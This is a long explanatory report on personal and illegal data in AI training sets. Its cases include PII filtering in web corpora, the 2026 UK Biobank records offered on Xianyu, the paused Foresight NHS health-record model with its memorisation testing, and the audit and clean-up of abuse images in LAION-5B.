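Builders of open web corpora usually remove much less. FineWeb's builders replace email addresses and public IP addresses in text from Common Crawl. The Dolma team also masks phone numbers in its corpus, which was used to train earlier Olmo models. Software can find these items easily because they follow fixed patterns, which names do not. In one of Burkin's tests on nursing notes, pattern matching alone caught only 25.7% of identifiers, even though the patterns also covered dates and record numbers. Web pages contain a different mix of identifiers, so the figure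 doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests how much a pattern-based filter can miss.

Medical web text gets no special protection by default. In *Where Does the Signal Live*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built FineMed, a corpus of French medical pages, from three existing web corpora. They relied on the sources' filters for language, quality and duplicates, selected the medical pages, and scored them for topic, educational value and density of medical terms. They describe no further step to de-identify the original pages. For a second version, they used a language model to rewrite the pages and replace names and addresses with varied fictional ones. The stated purpose is to make models trained on the text better at de-identification, but the substitution could also protect people named in the original pages.

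In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions, to see what such filtering leaves behind in practice. The dataset also comes from Common Crawl, though it is not a text corpus. They used software to flag possible personal data in a random 0.1% sample and checked the flagged items by hand.

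Researchers who examined a sample of a web dataset found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. They also found 168 résumés whose owners they could confirm were real people with an online presence. Scaled up, that is an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 résumés in the full dataset. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the owner's children.

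CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and checked by hand those where the original detector had found no face. The original detector had missed real human faces in 854 images, which implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces across the dataset. This is a lower bound because the team could count only faces that its own tools flagged. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise.

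The curators had warned that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, but they did not say how much or what kind. The personal data went undocumented until outsiders looked for it. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times without being bound by an agreement like MIMIC's.

### Private on one page, public on another

A de-identification tool for clinical notes has two advantages over one for web text. Each note has a patient whose privacy the tool is meant to protect, and Safe Harbor specifies what to remove. Whether an identifier needs protection also depends on where it appears. According to HHS guidance, a name and phone number in a public phone book are not protected health information, but the same details become protected when a clinic's records link them to treatment.

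Suppose the nurse's blog post about glucose tests names Frederick Banting, who helped discover insulin, and a neighbour who has just learned that she has diabetes. Deleting every name would protect the neighbour but also remove a fact that a language model ought to learn. Deleting only the neighbour's name requires knowledge of who is famous and for what, and even that may not be enough, since a famous person's medical history can be private too.

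A list of famous people would help only a little. Hong and colleagues searched their sample for about 48,000 well-known people and found them in about 113,000 items. Their software flagged a name in 1.3 million captions. Many of those flags were wrong, but most of the names probably belonged to people who were not on any such list.

Consent is also hard to infer from a web page. Hong and colleagues describe a high school student who gave a news interview about attending a queer event and whose photo and name ended up in the dataset. The student had agreed to appear in the article, but that does not imply consent to training a model on it. Legal protection varies by jurisdiction. EU data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, while California's exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

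Corpus builders can still borrow parts of the health-data approach. They could replace private details with fictional ones instead of leaving gaps, and publish their filters' recall on a hand-labelled sample of pages. They could also leave out whole categories of risky material, as MIMIC's team did with social histories. In the CommonPool sample, three image-hosting sites supplied 134 of the 168 confirmed résumés. Blocking those sites would also remove many harmless images, but a résumé classifier could remove most of the résumés without having to identify names.

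Health-data practices for corrections are harder to borrow because someone has to take responsibility for making them. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of web images, and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that removal was up to the website hosting the images. Even when a site takes an image down, copies may remain elsewhere. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, but the dataset still held the captions for those images, including any names in them.

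## UK Biobank and the de-identified records offered for sale in 2026

For 12 years UK Biobank, a British charity, relied mainly on contracts to protect the data it shared, much as PhysioNet does with MIMIC. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers, who answered questions about their health, gave biological samples, and agreed to let researchers around the world follow their health through their medical records. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese marketplace appeared to be offering those records.

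UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published the fullest account that June. Its report describes failures frankly, but it is not an outside investigation, because all five members already sat on other UK Biobank committees. They did hire an independent risk expert to comment.

### From downloads to a platform

From 2012, research institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, normally for three years, and their approved researchers downloaded coded records to their own computers. The agreement required them to keep the data secure, not pass it on, and delete it when the project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received data this way.

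Whole genomes were too large to download, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud-based Research Analysis Platform to all its researchers. Researchers could still download most other data until 2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default. It marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing project workspaces.

Researchers needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. Someone could therefore alter a table of participants' records, save it as a result and download it. Policy and training forbade this, but nobody checked the files before they were downloaded. UK Biobank met the "safe outputs" part of the Five Safes by reviewing researchers' publications, which could not catch a file that no publication mentioned.

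UK Biobank knew about the gap. In April 2025 it published *Airlock Software for Research Analysis Platform*, a notice to potential suppliers of software for checking files leaving the platform. It had also agreed with NHS England and the government that general practice records would not go on the platform until such checks existed. But it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and kept the platform open for the other data while it developed an automated system.

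### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about records for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

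The listing in the email advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. When staff posed as a buyer, the seller sent screenshots, and UK Biobank's analysts traced the data in them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

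Another listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot of coded identifiers. UK Biobank had issued those identifiers to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, run with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and said it was not the hospital's. UK Biobank's analysts then traced that dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. As of the June report, nobody had explained how the Beijing identifiers got into the advertisement.

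The remaining listing gave too little detail to trace, so UK Biobank had a monitoring company obtain an extract. The extract matched a project at Tongji Hospital, whose lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered colleague's account.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the data and then exported it from the platform. However, it could not independently verify what the hospitals told it, and it does not know who stood to gain. It also believes that no data was sold. This is hard to confirm because Xianyu only carries the advertisements, and sellers deliver through other channels, such as cloud storage. Investigators obtained data connected with two of the listings, which suggests the sellers could deliver.

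Audit logs may settle some of these questions, but not all. The company that runs the platform supplied logs going back to mid-2024, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete. A log can show which account exported a file, but if people share a login, it identifies only the account's owner, not the person who exported the file. The logs also cannot show what happened to data downloaded in earlier years, some of which the Second Xiangya project also held.

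Monitoring did not reveal the problem either. The platform company checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened, and UK Biobank's web searches had not flagged the listings. The risk expert concluded that without the tip-off the charity might never have known about them. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) points out that the people involved had access that UK Biobank had already approved, so review before access could not by itself have prevented the incident. Inoue argues that audit logs help only if an institution has a duty to investigate what they show and act on it.

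### Bans, letters and a closed platform

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba removed the listings and set up keyword searches to catch new ones. On 23 April, the day a minister told Parliament about the listings, UK Biobank shut the platform to all researchers and stopped analyses that were still running. It also banned the four hospitals whose own projects or identifiers linked them to the three listings. The June report describes UK Biobank writing to the Shanghai hospital but does not mention a ban.

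UK Biobank then contacted about 425,000 participants, 313,000 by email and the rest by post. Many had already heard the news from the media, and the committee found that the delay in contacting them caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, about one in 2,700 of those contacted.

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. One says the board should hear of an incident within 24 hours, and another says UK Biobank should be able to write to every participant on the same day. Two others call for an outside security review and a permanent security team. The remaining five cover access procedures, the deletion of downloaded copies, a block on further downloads of participants' records, research into re-identification, and how much risk the board is willing to accept.

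### Checking files before they leave

In an output check, a file that a researcher wants to take out first goes to a holding area, or airlock, where a person or a program decides whether it contains only results. UK Biobank wants a program that would use AI to sort files so that staff need to inspect fewer of them.

The size of an exported file does not show whether it contains research results or participants' records. In the first message to participants, Rory Collins, the chief executive, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files. But a table with a seven-digit identifier and a four-character diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people is only about 6.5 megabytes, while the legitimate results of a genetic study, with a row for each of several million variants, can be much larger. A checker therefore has to look at what the rows represent, and should also look for small groups,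 since a count of one or two people may reveal who they are.

The committee's report states that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once output checks are in place. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was also positive, and called keeping participant-level data on the platform the most important change. That change would have made these exports much harder. But a determined user could still disguise records as results or photograph a screen, and output checks don't stop a researcher from lending a colleague a login. Trained models such as Foresight are even harder to check because they may have memorised participants' data.

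### Reopening and the regulators

UK Biobank initially expected to reopen the platform in early May. In a later notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins planned a phased return from September, at first with no downloads. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated ones by early 2027. The committee's report also gives a later date of April to June 2027 for the automated system. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, a UK Biobank guidance page, lists three conditions: outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the bodies that supply health records must approve, and each institution must have met its obligations.

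The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that a security company had cleared it but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health-data bodies, according to the Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (Caixin, 2026). On 13 November, Caixin still described the reopening as yet to come. The University of Manchester has invited users to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", but its notice does not make clear whether anyone has regained access. UK Biobank has also stopped taking applications for new projects and hopes to resume in late 2026.

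The ICO confirmed on 24 April that it was making inquiries (Figueiredo, 2026, *Biobank’s volunteer health data breach prompts UK data protection inquiries*). Its criminal investigators separately asked UK Biobank for information to find out whether someone outside the charity had committed an offence. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision in either matter by early December. In July, the government published general guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, which focuses on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

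### Accidental exposure in shared code

Participants' records had reached the public web before the Xianyu listings, usually by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded whole project folders to the code-sharing site GitHub with the data still in them. The committee also names Gitee, Zenodo and Software Heritage. Because Software Heritage archives copies of public code from other sites, deleting the original upload may not remove the data.

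medConfidential's *consolidated biobank questions* (2026), a list of questions from a group that campaigns for medical privacy, criticises how UK Biobank handled these leaks. According to medConfidential, the charity had no effective way to contact the researchers responsible and fell back on sending legal takedown requests to the hosting companies. This is a critic's account, but the committee agrees that UK Biobank was too slow to police how researchers used the data. Its proposed remedy is to keep the records on the platform, so that researchers have no data in their folders to upload by mistake.

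### How identifiable the records are

UK Biobank says it supplies only de-identified data. It removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and withholds rare occupations and unedited free text. It gives locations only on request, normally to the nearest square kilometre, and blurs the faces in brain scans. The committee's report calls the resulting data pseudonymised, which under the ICO's approach means it is still personal data.

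The report is slightly inconsistent about the risk of re-identification. In the covering letter, the chair tells participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". Later, the report says that a motivated person could identify a participant, though not easily, by combining the records with public information.

UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone re-identified a participant without that participant's cooperation, and it reports this as fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years. That figure is a poor measure of the underlying risk because it counts only known cases, and someone who looked up a neighbour's record would have no reason to report it.

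In the case that did involve cooperation, a test in the Guardian newspaper matched a volunteer to a record. Because the volunteer helped, the test is weak evidence about what a stranger could do, but it is better evidence about relatives, employers and former partners, who may already know the necessary facts. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* also argues that removing names stops people from finding someone they don't know, but that anyone who knows something about a participant may be able to read the rest of the record.

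A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a file gives the month and year of birth of 500,000 people, spread evenly over 30 years. About 1,400 of them share any given month. If an acquaintance knows a participant's month and year of birth, plus one operation and its date, and only one participant in 2,000 has a matching operation entry, then on average about 0.7 other people will fit. The acquaintance would still need to know that the person took part in UK Biobank, and the real odds depend on which fields the file contains.

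The committee found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on these risks. It recommended a joint study with other health-data projects that would take account of current AI models and what participants post on social media. The recommendation is sensible, but it fits poorly with the confident reassurances UK Biobank gave participants in April.

### What the custodian could and could not do

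UK Biobank's own copy of the data was its most useful tool after the leak, because analysts could compare a few rows in a screenshot with the original records and use the coded identifiers to determine which project had received them. But when a second informant sent a sample dataset allegedly connected with a Chinese training company, the analysts could not conclusively link it to any project.

Developers who share a corpus with known partners could copy this practice by using different document identifiers in each partner's copy, or by adding a few unique documents to each one. They could then trace a leaked copy to the partner that received it, unless someone had removed these marks. This would not work for a corpus that anyone can download anonymously, such as DataComp CommonPool.

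Recalling copies was much harder than tracing them. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they deleted their data after their agreements ended. About 1,200 projects could still keep downloaded data in April 2026, the last of them until April 2027. The agreements let UK Biobank audit deletion, but it had not used that power firmly enough to know where all the copies were. Even a thorough audit would miss copies that a researcher had passed on, and participants who withdraw now cannot have their data removed from those copies.

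Still, UK Biobank has a list of the institutions that received its data, a contract with each, and control over a platform they want to use. Collins has made confirmed deletion a condition of returning to the platform, which gives institutions a strong reason to reply. People who build a scraped dataset with many mirrors usually have none of these. They can take down their own copy, as LAION did with LAION-5B, and ask others to do the same, but someone who already has the whole dataset loses nothing by ignoring the request.

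## Foresight, a generative model trained on England's health records

Foresight is a generative model built much like a language model, but it learned from coded medical histories instead of text. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of nearly everyone in England, after an earlier version had used the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project in a dispute over whether the records could be used to train it at all. UK Biobank lost control of records because researchers could take them off its platform, but nobody has shown that any record left NHS England's trusted research environment through Foresight.

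### A medical history as a sequence of tokens

The researchers got the data through CVD-COVID-UK, the consortium that harmonised Welsh and English records. The consortium is part of a programme led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The project's entry in a public register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists 29 datasets, including general practice records, hospital admissions, dispensed medicines, mental health services, vaccinations and deaths. The data cover November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

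Hospitals and GP surgeries had already coded most of these events, so each code could become a token. Ellershaw's 2025 slides, *Foresight*, describe a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, including ICD-10 codes for diagnoses, OPCS-4 codes for operations and SNOMED CT codes for general clinical terms. A simplified, invented history might read: female, 2019, age 61, type 2 diabetes, metformin, 2021, age 63, positive COVID-19 test, hospital admission.

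The model's input has to include both the patient's age as it advances and the calendar year. The year matters because a cough in 2018 and a cough in 2020 had different likely causes. If every date had its own token, the vocabulary would keep growing and the model would have no token for next year. The researchers therefore wanted a scheme that used a limited number of time tokens and still worked for years outside the training data.

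During training, the model receives part of a history and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the event that followed. If the woman's next event was a heart attack, the penalty is 3.9 if the model assigned it a probability of 2%, and 0.7 if it assigned 50%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over billions of events.

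To make a forecast, researchers have the model continue one patient's history many times. If 30 of 1,000 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 3%. The model can estimate the risk of any outcome in its vocabulary. The team evaluated its forecasts for about 1,500 diseases, both over all of 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection.

### Conflicting figures

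Published descriptions of Foresight give different sizes for the model. *Foresight-SDE*, an undated poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes a model still in training. The researchers also released a preprint in August 2026. The campaign group medConfidential discusses the preprint at length in *The Adolescent Health Study*, a post that is very hostile to the project.

| Document | People | Events |
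|---|---|---|
| Poster by Ellershaw and colleagues | 51 million | 13 billion |
| Slides by Ellershaw | 57 million | about 8 billion |
| Case study by NHS England | about 57 million | over 10 billion |
| Post by medConfidential on the preprint | 55 million | not given |

The preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, mentions "several iterations" of the model, including one trained on the full training set, so the figures may describe different versions of the data. The slides are probably the best guide to a finished training run because they give the data, model and hardware together. They describe about 8 billion events from eight datasets, or roughly 140 per person, and a model with 243 million parameters that took four days to train on eight graphics processors.

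Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reported that Foresight used Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The slides clarify that the researchers used only the Llama design and started from random parameters, so Foresight inherited nothing that Meta's model had learned. If they had started from Meta's trained model, Foresight's provenance would also have included a large body of text whose contents Meta had not fully disclosed.

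### The pause of June 2025

NHS England collected the general practice records during the pandemic for pandemic-related purposes. UK LLC's *NHS England dataset restrictions*, which sets out another research group's terms for the same dataset, states, "Research must be related to COVID-19."

On 29 May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England asking it to pause Foresight and refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known the model was using these records and that it was unclear whether the project had followed the correct processes, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs are legally responsible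 for their patients' data and wanted to be sure that nobody was using it "beyond its scope".

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also defended the project, pointing out that the researchers had approval, that they worked inside the secure environment, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed their data sharing agreement.

A minister's answer to Parliament, *NHS* (Merron, 2025), shows how both sides could be right. The GP advisory group gave advice on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Individual projects then needed approval from the consortium's board and from NHS England's representative on it. Foresight began in December 2023, so the GPs' representatives had advised on a broad agreement more than two years before anyone proposed to train this model under it.

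### Was Foresight COVID-19 research?

The researchers had a reasonable case that their use of the data was permitted. They evaluated the model on the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic, and according to Ellershaw's slides, the data was available only for COVID-19 research. They also kept the model and its predictions under the same agreement as the data.

But the project had wider goals. According to its register entry, the model could be used to find people at risk of emergency admission or to simulate clinical trials of medicines, and NHS England's case study lists expanding "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a goal. Predicting who will have a heart attack after catching COVID-19 easily fits the permitted purpose, but the same model can, without any change, make that prediction for people who never caught it. "Related to COVID-19" works as a limit for a study with one question,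 but it is much less clear how it applies to a model that can be used to answer thousands.

medConfidential complained to the ICO in July 2025. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argued that Foresight should have gone to NHS England's independent data advisory group, and that removing names had not stopped the records being personal data. On the second point the ICO's guidance on pseudonymised data supports it. The difference from anonymised data was easy to lose in public statements. The British Heart Foundation's chief scientist, for example, described the data as "anonymous".

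The complaint also cites minutes showing that in June 2025 NHS England ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects. The advisory group then reviewed the projects waiting to start and did not support most of them. This is good evidence that the consortium's approval was easier to get than the group's, but only indirect evidence about Foresight, which the group never assessed.

Little has been published about the outcome, and most of it comes from medConfidential. It reports that the ICO found NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. As a result, the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed, by medConfidential's account. But the same post refers to an ICO finding that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential disputes the finding about HDR UK, partly because the preprint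 gives an HDR UK email address as the first contact for people who want the data. This is weak evidence, because an office can handle enquiries without making the decisions.

In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential adds that the investigation report does not seem to be public and that the researchers have not submitted Foresight for approval. The project is still paused. When the pause began, the researchers had calculated performance figures but had not asked to export them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the model works. NHS England nevertheless credits the model with "significant potential benefits" in its case study.

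NHS England knew which national datasets the project could use, who had access, when they got it and under which agreement. medConfidential questions one omission from the preprint's list of datasets, but the GPs' objection doesn't depend on whether the list is complete. A provenance record can show that an item came from a GP surgery in 2021 for COVID-19 research, but someone still has to decide whether training a general model counts as COVID-19 research, and the terms may change later. In 2026 ministers allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data, although posts in medConfidential's *Tag Archives* describe the new rule as covering only groups, such as UK Biobank's volunteers, who consented to research.

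### What a trained model can reveal

Anything researchers take out of NHS England's environment must pass a check, according to NHS England's *Output your results from the SDE*. A file of 243 million parameters has no rows or small counts to inspect, but it may still contain information about individuals. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, place a trained model between a summary statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much detail it retains.

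If someone enters the first ten events in a neighbour's history and the model returns the neighbour's later diagnoses, it may have memorised the record, or it may have predicted them from common patterns, such as many people with diabetes going on to take metformin. To tell the difference, researchers can compare the model with one trained on the same data without the neighbour's record. If only the first model predicts a rare later diagnosis, it has learned something from that record. European regulators propose this kind of comparison in draft guidelines on anonymisation from July 2026, which Brännvall and colleagues analyse. The guidelines do not bind the UK.

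Foresight has about four parameters for each of the 57 million people in its data, far too few to store all their complete histories, though it could still retain some unusual ones. Newer models may have more capacity to memorise individual records because, other things being equal, less training data per parameter leaves more capacity for this. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a medical event model trained on a dataset of more than 300 million patients' records, with roughly 75 tokens of training data per parameter, compared with about 1,000 for its predecessors.

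Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's penalty on the records used, so an unusually low penalty on one person's history suggests that it was among them. A successful guess would reveal a diagnosis if the model had been trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, but it would reveal very little for Foresight, because almost everyone in England is in the data.

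Full coverage makes a different attack, identifying people from a few known facts, more dangerous. medConfidential's *brief response to the Call for Evidence* (2026) quotes the Goldacre Review, a government-commissioned report on health data, which compares a 5% sample with a whole population. If three known facts match only one record in the sample, the attacker can be only 5% sure it belongs to the right person, because 19 other people outside the sample may also match. In data on the whole population, a unique match is certain to be the right person. Anyone who extracted a distinctive history from Foresight could therefore be fairly confident about whose it was.

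### Checking a model before release

In 2022, the British project GRAIMATTER recommended that staff of trusted research environments assess a trained model for disclosure risk before releasing it. Some older kinds of model, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, can reveal training records without a sophisticated attack because they store those records in order to work. A later open-source toolkit, SACRO-ML, helps staff check models by flagging risky training settings and running simulated attacks, including membership inference.

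The operators of a data platform can also rule out training generative models in advance. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English GP records, lists the kinds of analysis it supports in its *Analytic Methods Policy*. The policy takes into account the unknown privacy risks of generative models and the limited capacity of the platform's output checkers.

Simulated attacks are useful mainly when they succeed, because an attack may fail either because the model is safe or because the attack is weak. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If the checker tries it on 1,000 training records, one flag is expected by chance, and three or fewer would not look suspicious. If the model leaks three records in every 1,000 and the test catches them all, the expected number of flags rises to about four, but there would still be three or fewer about 43% of the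 time. In a dataset of 57 million people, a leak at that rate would affect 171,000 people.

Testing more records would help, but an average can still hide one badly exposed patient. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want tests to come with a stated detection limit, as medical laboratory tests do, and testers to validate them on cases with known answers. Foresight has no published result of this kind. In its 2025 complaint, medConfidential said the project had not worked out how to show that the model contained no personal data.

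Differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds whatever attack someone uses. The trainer adds random noise so that including or excluding one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. But if a record is a single medical event, the limit for a person with 140 events is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is worthless as protection. The noise therefore has to protect a person's whole history, which may make the model less accurate, especially for the rare diseases that Foresight was meant to help with.

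### Purpose records and model checks for AI developers

AI developers could use both practices, most easily for data they hold as custodians. A company that keeps customers' conversations to run a chatbot might later want them for fine-tuning. It would need to record the purpose it gave customers, the date, and whether that purpose included training a generative model. According to medConfidential, NHS England's advisory group later advised that applications for the consortium's projects should disclose any plan to create models. A developer could ask for the same disclosure on its internal request form. The purpose is harder to establish for web pages, because a licence that allows copying may not mention training.

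The restriction also has to apply to any model trained on the data, as Foresight's researchers intended. The document-level records that help a developer trace planted text would also show which models were trained on data that lacked permission. ZME Science reports that one person's record cannot be removed from a trained model like Foresight. The team could, however, delete the record and retrain the model, which would take only 768 processor-hours (eight processors for four days). Retraining a frontier model to honour one objection would take vastly more computation, so its developer has a much stronger reason to settle permissions before training.

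Model checks also need preparation before training. A developer could set aside a random sample of documents and never train on them, which would later give testers a fair comparison for membership inference. It could also add invented records, some once and some many times, to measure how many repetitions are needed before the test detects them. The developer can do both without help from whoever wrote the original text, but it must keep the training data, or at least a good sample of it, because testers cannot repeat the comparison once the data is gone.

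A developer's options for dealing with a problem found later depend on how it offers the model. If customers can only send queries to the developer's servers, the developer can block some requests or withdraw the model. NHS England could pause Foresight because the only copies were inside its own environment. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone may have a copy, so pausing the model has little effect.

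## Audits of AI datasets after their release

NHS England could say which datasets went into Foresight because it had supplied them. Builders of AI datasets have often released them without knowing much about their contents, and outsiders have had to examine them afterwards, as Hong and colleagues did for personal data in CommonPool. In 2023, one audit searched for illegal images in LAION-5B, a dataset made from Common Crawl links, and another traced the licences and sources of more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets.

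### What Common Crawl records about a page

Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl.

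The crawler cannot visit every address in its database, which held 25 billion in August 2023, so it favours domains with a high "harmonic centrality". A domain's score is the sum of 1/d over all other domains with a path of links to it, where d is the number of links in the shortest path. If two domains link directly to a nurse's blog and four more link only to those two, the blog scores 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a higher score and copies more pages from it. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that this measure avoids spam better than others, but a high-scoring site can still give the wrong reference range for glucose.

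For each page, Common Crawl's crawler saves the address, the time of capture to the second, the server's IP address and the headers that the server sent. It also saves a digest, a short code calculated from the content, which changes if the content changes. Separate files hold the page's links and its plain text, with the detected language. Common Crawl's *Get Started* shows these records for Wikipedia's article on Saturn, where the headers include the time of the last edit. Anyone can therefore check what a server returned for a given address at the time of capture. But the record has no standard field for the author or the licence.

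Common Crawl deliberately leaves most content checks to others. Its director told Baack that someone measuring hate speech would need the hateful pages, so content classification was "up to the downstream user". Spam is the main exception, and staff step in when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* also bars users from republishing the pages beyond fair use or doing anything illegal with them.

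A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset's purpose, contents and origin. In *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, Morris (2022) told other users on a mailing list that he had never seen a datasheet for the Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl has since added quality and topic labels from IBM, which help users filter pages but don't establish where the text originally came from.

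### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, built LAION-5B by extracting image links and their captions from Common Crawl. The dataset had more than 5.85 billion entries but contained no images, as LAION (2023) stressed, so anyone training a model on it had to download the images from the links. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, trained it on parts of the dataset.

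LAION had published a *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset* and run its own filters for illegal content. Its leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse images in their datasets as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. They knew how they had made the dataset and what it might contain, but not which entries were illegal.

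Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reports a Stanford Internet Observatory search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). To narrow the search, Thiel started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He sent these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces each image to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The fingerprints are "perceptual", so a resized copy can still match. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files.

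Neither method can find an image that nobody has catalogued, so Thiel also looked for entries whose embeddings, or numerical summaries, were close to those of images already found. The researchers did not view abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

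The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. The true number was probably higher, because the search started with flagged links and could easily have missed images that the classifier wrongly scored as safe.

### Cleaning the dataset and its copies

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, after hearing about the findings from the press a day before the report came out. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complains that Stanford should have warned it first, as security researchers usually warn a software company before publishing a flaw. The complaint is reasonable, but an earlier warning would not have removed the copies other people already had.

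The clean-up took eight months. Child-protection organisations in Canada and the UK gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION compared them with hashes of the images in its dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 because a study had shown that an attacker could poison the dataset by changing the image behind a link. The old hashes let LAION find matches without opening any links, including matches for images that had since disappeared from the web.

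LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The number of matches depended heavily on the source of the hashes. The British list matched only 18 links, the much longer Canadian list matched 1,129, and a short list from Thiel matched 1,714, with some overlap.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to potential abuse images, but this bound covers only material that its partners had catalogued by July 2024, not images that no one had reported. Exact hashes would also miss an altered copy unless the lists included that version. As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. It released the result in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, and required users to state their affiliation before downloading it.

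Random sampling would have helped little here. The 2,236 links made up one in 2.6 million, and a 0.1% sample like the one Hong and colleagues drew from CommonPool would contain about two of them. The audit and the clean-up both depended on organisations that had spent years compiling lists of illegal images and had the authority to handle such images.

LAION asked people with old copies to delete them, or to clean them by removing every entry missing from the new release. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which few are illegal. This was voluntary, and LAION had no way to confirm who had done it. The Stanford Internet Observatory had warned that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the actual data.

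Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel welcomed Re-LAION but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it the day before Re-LAION's release. The company described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models.

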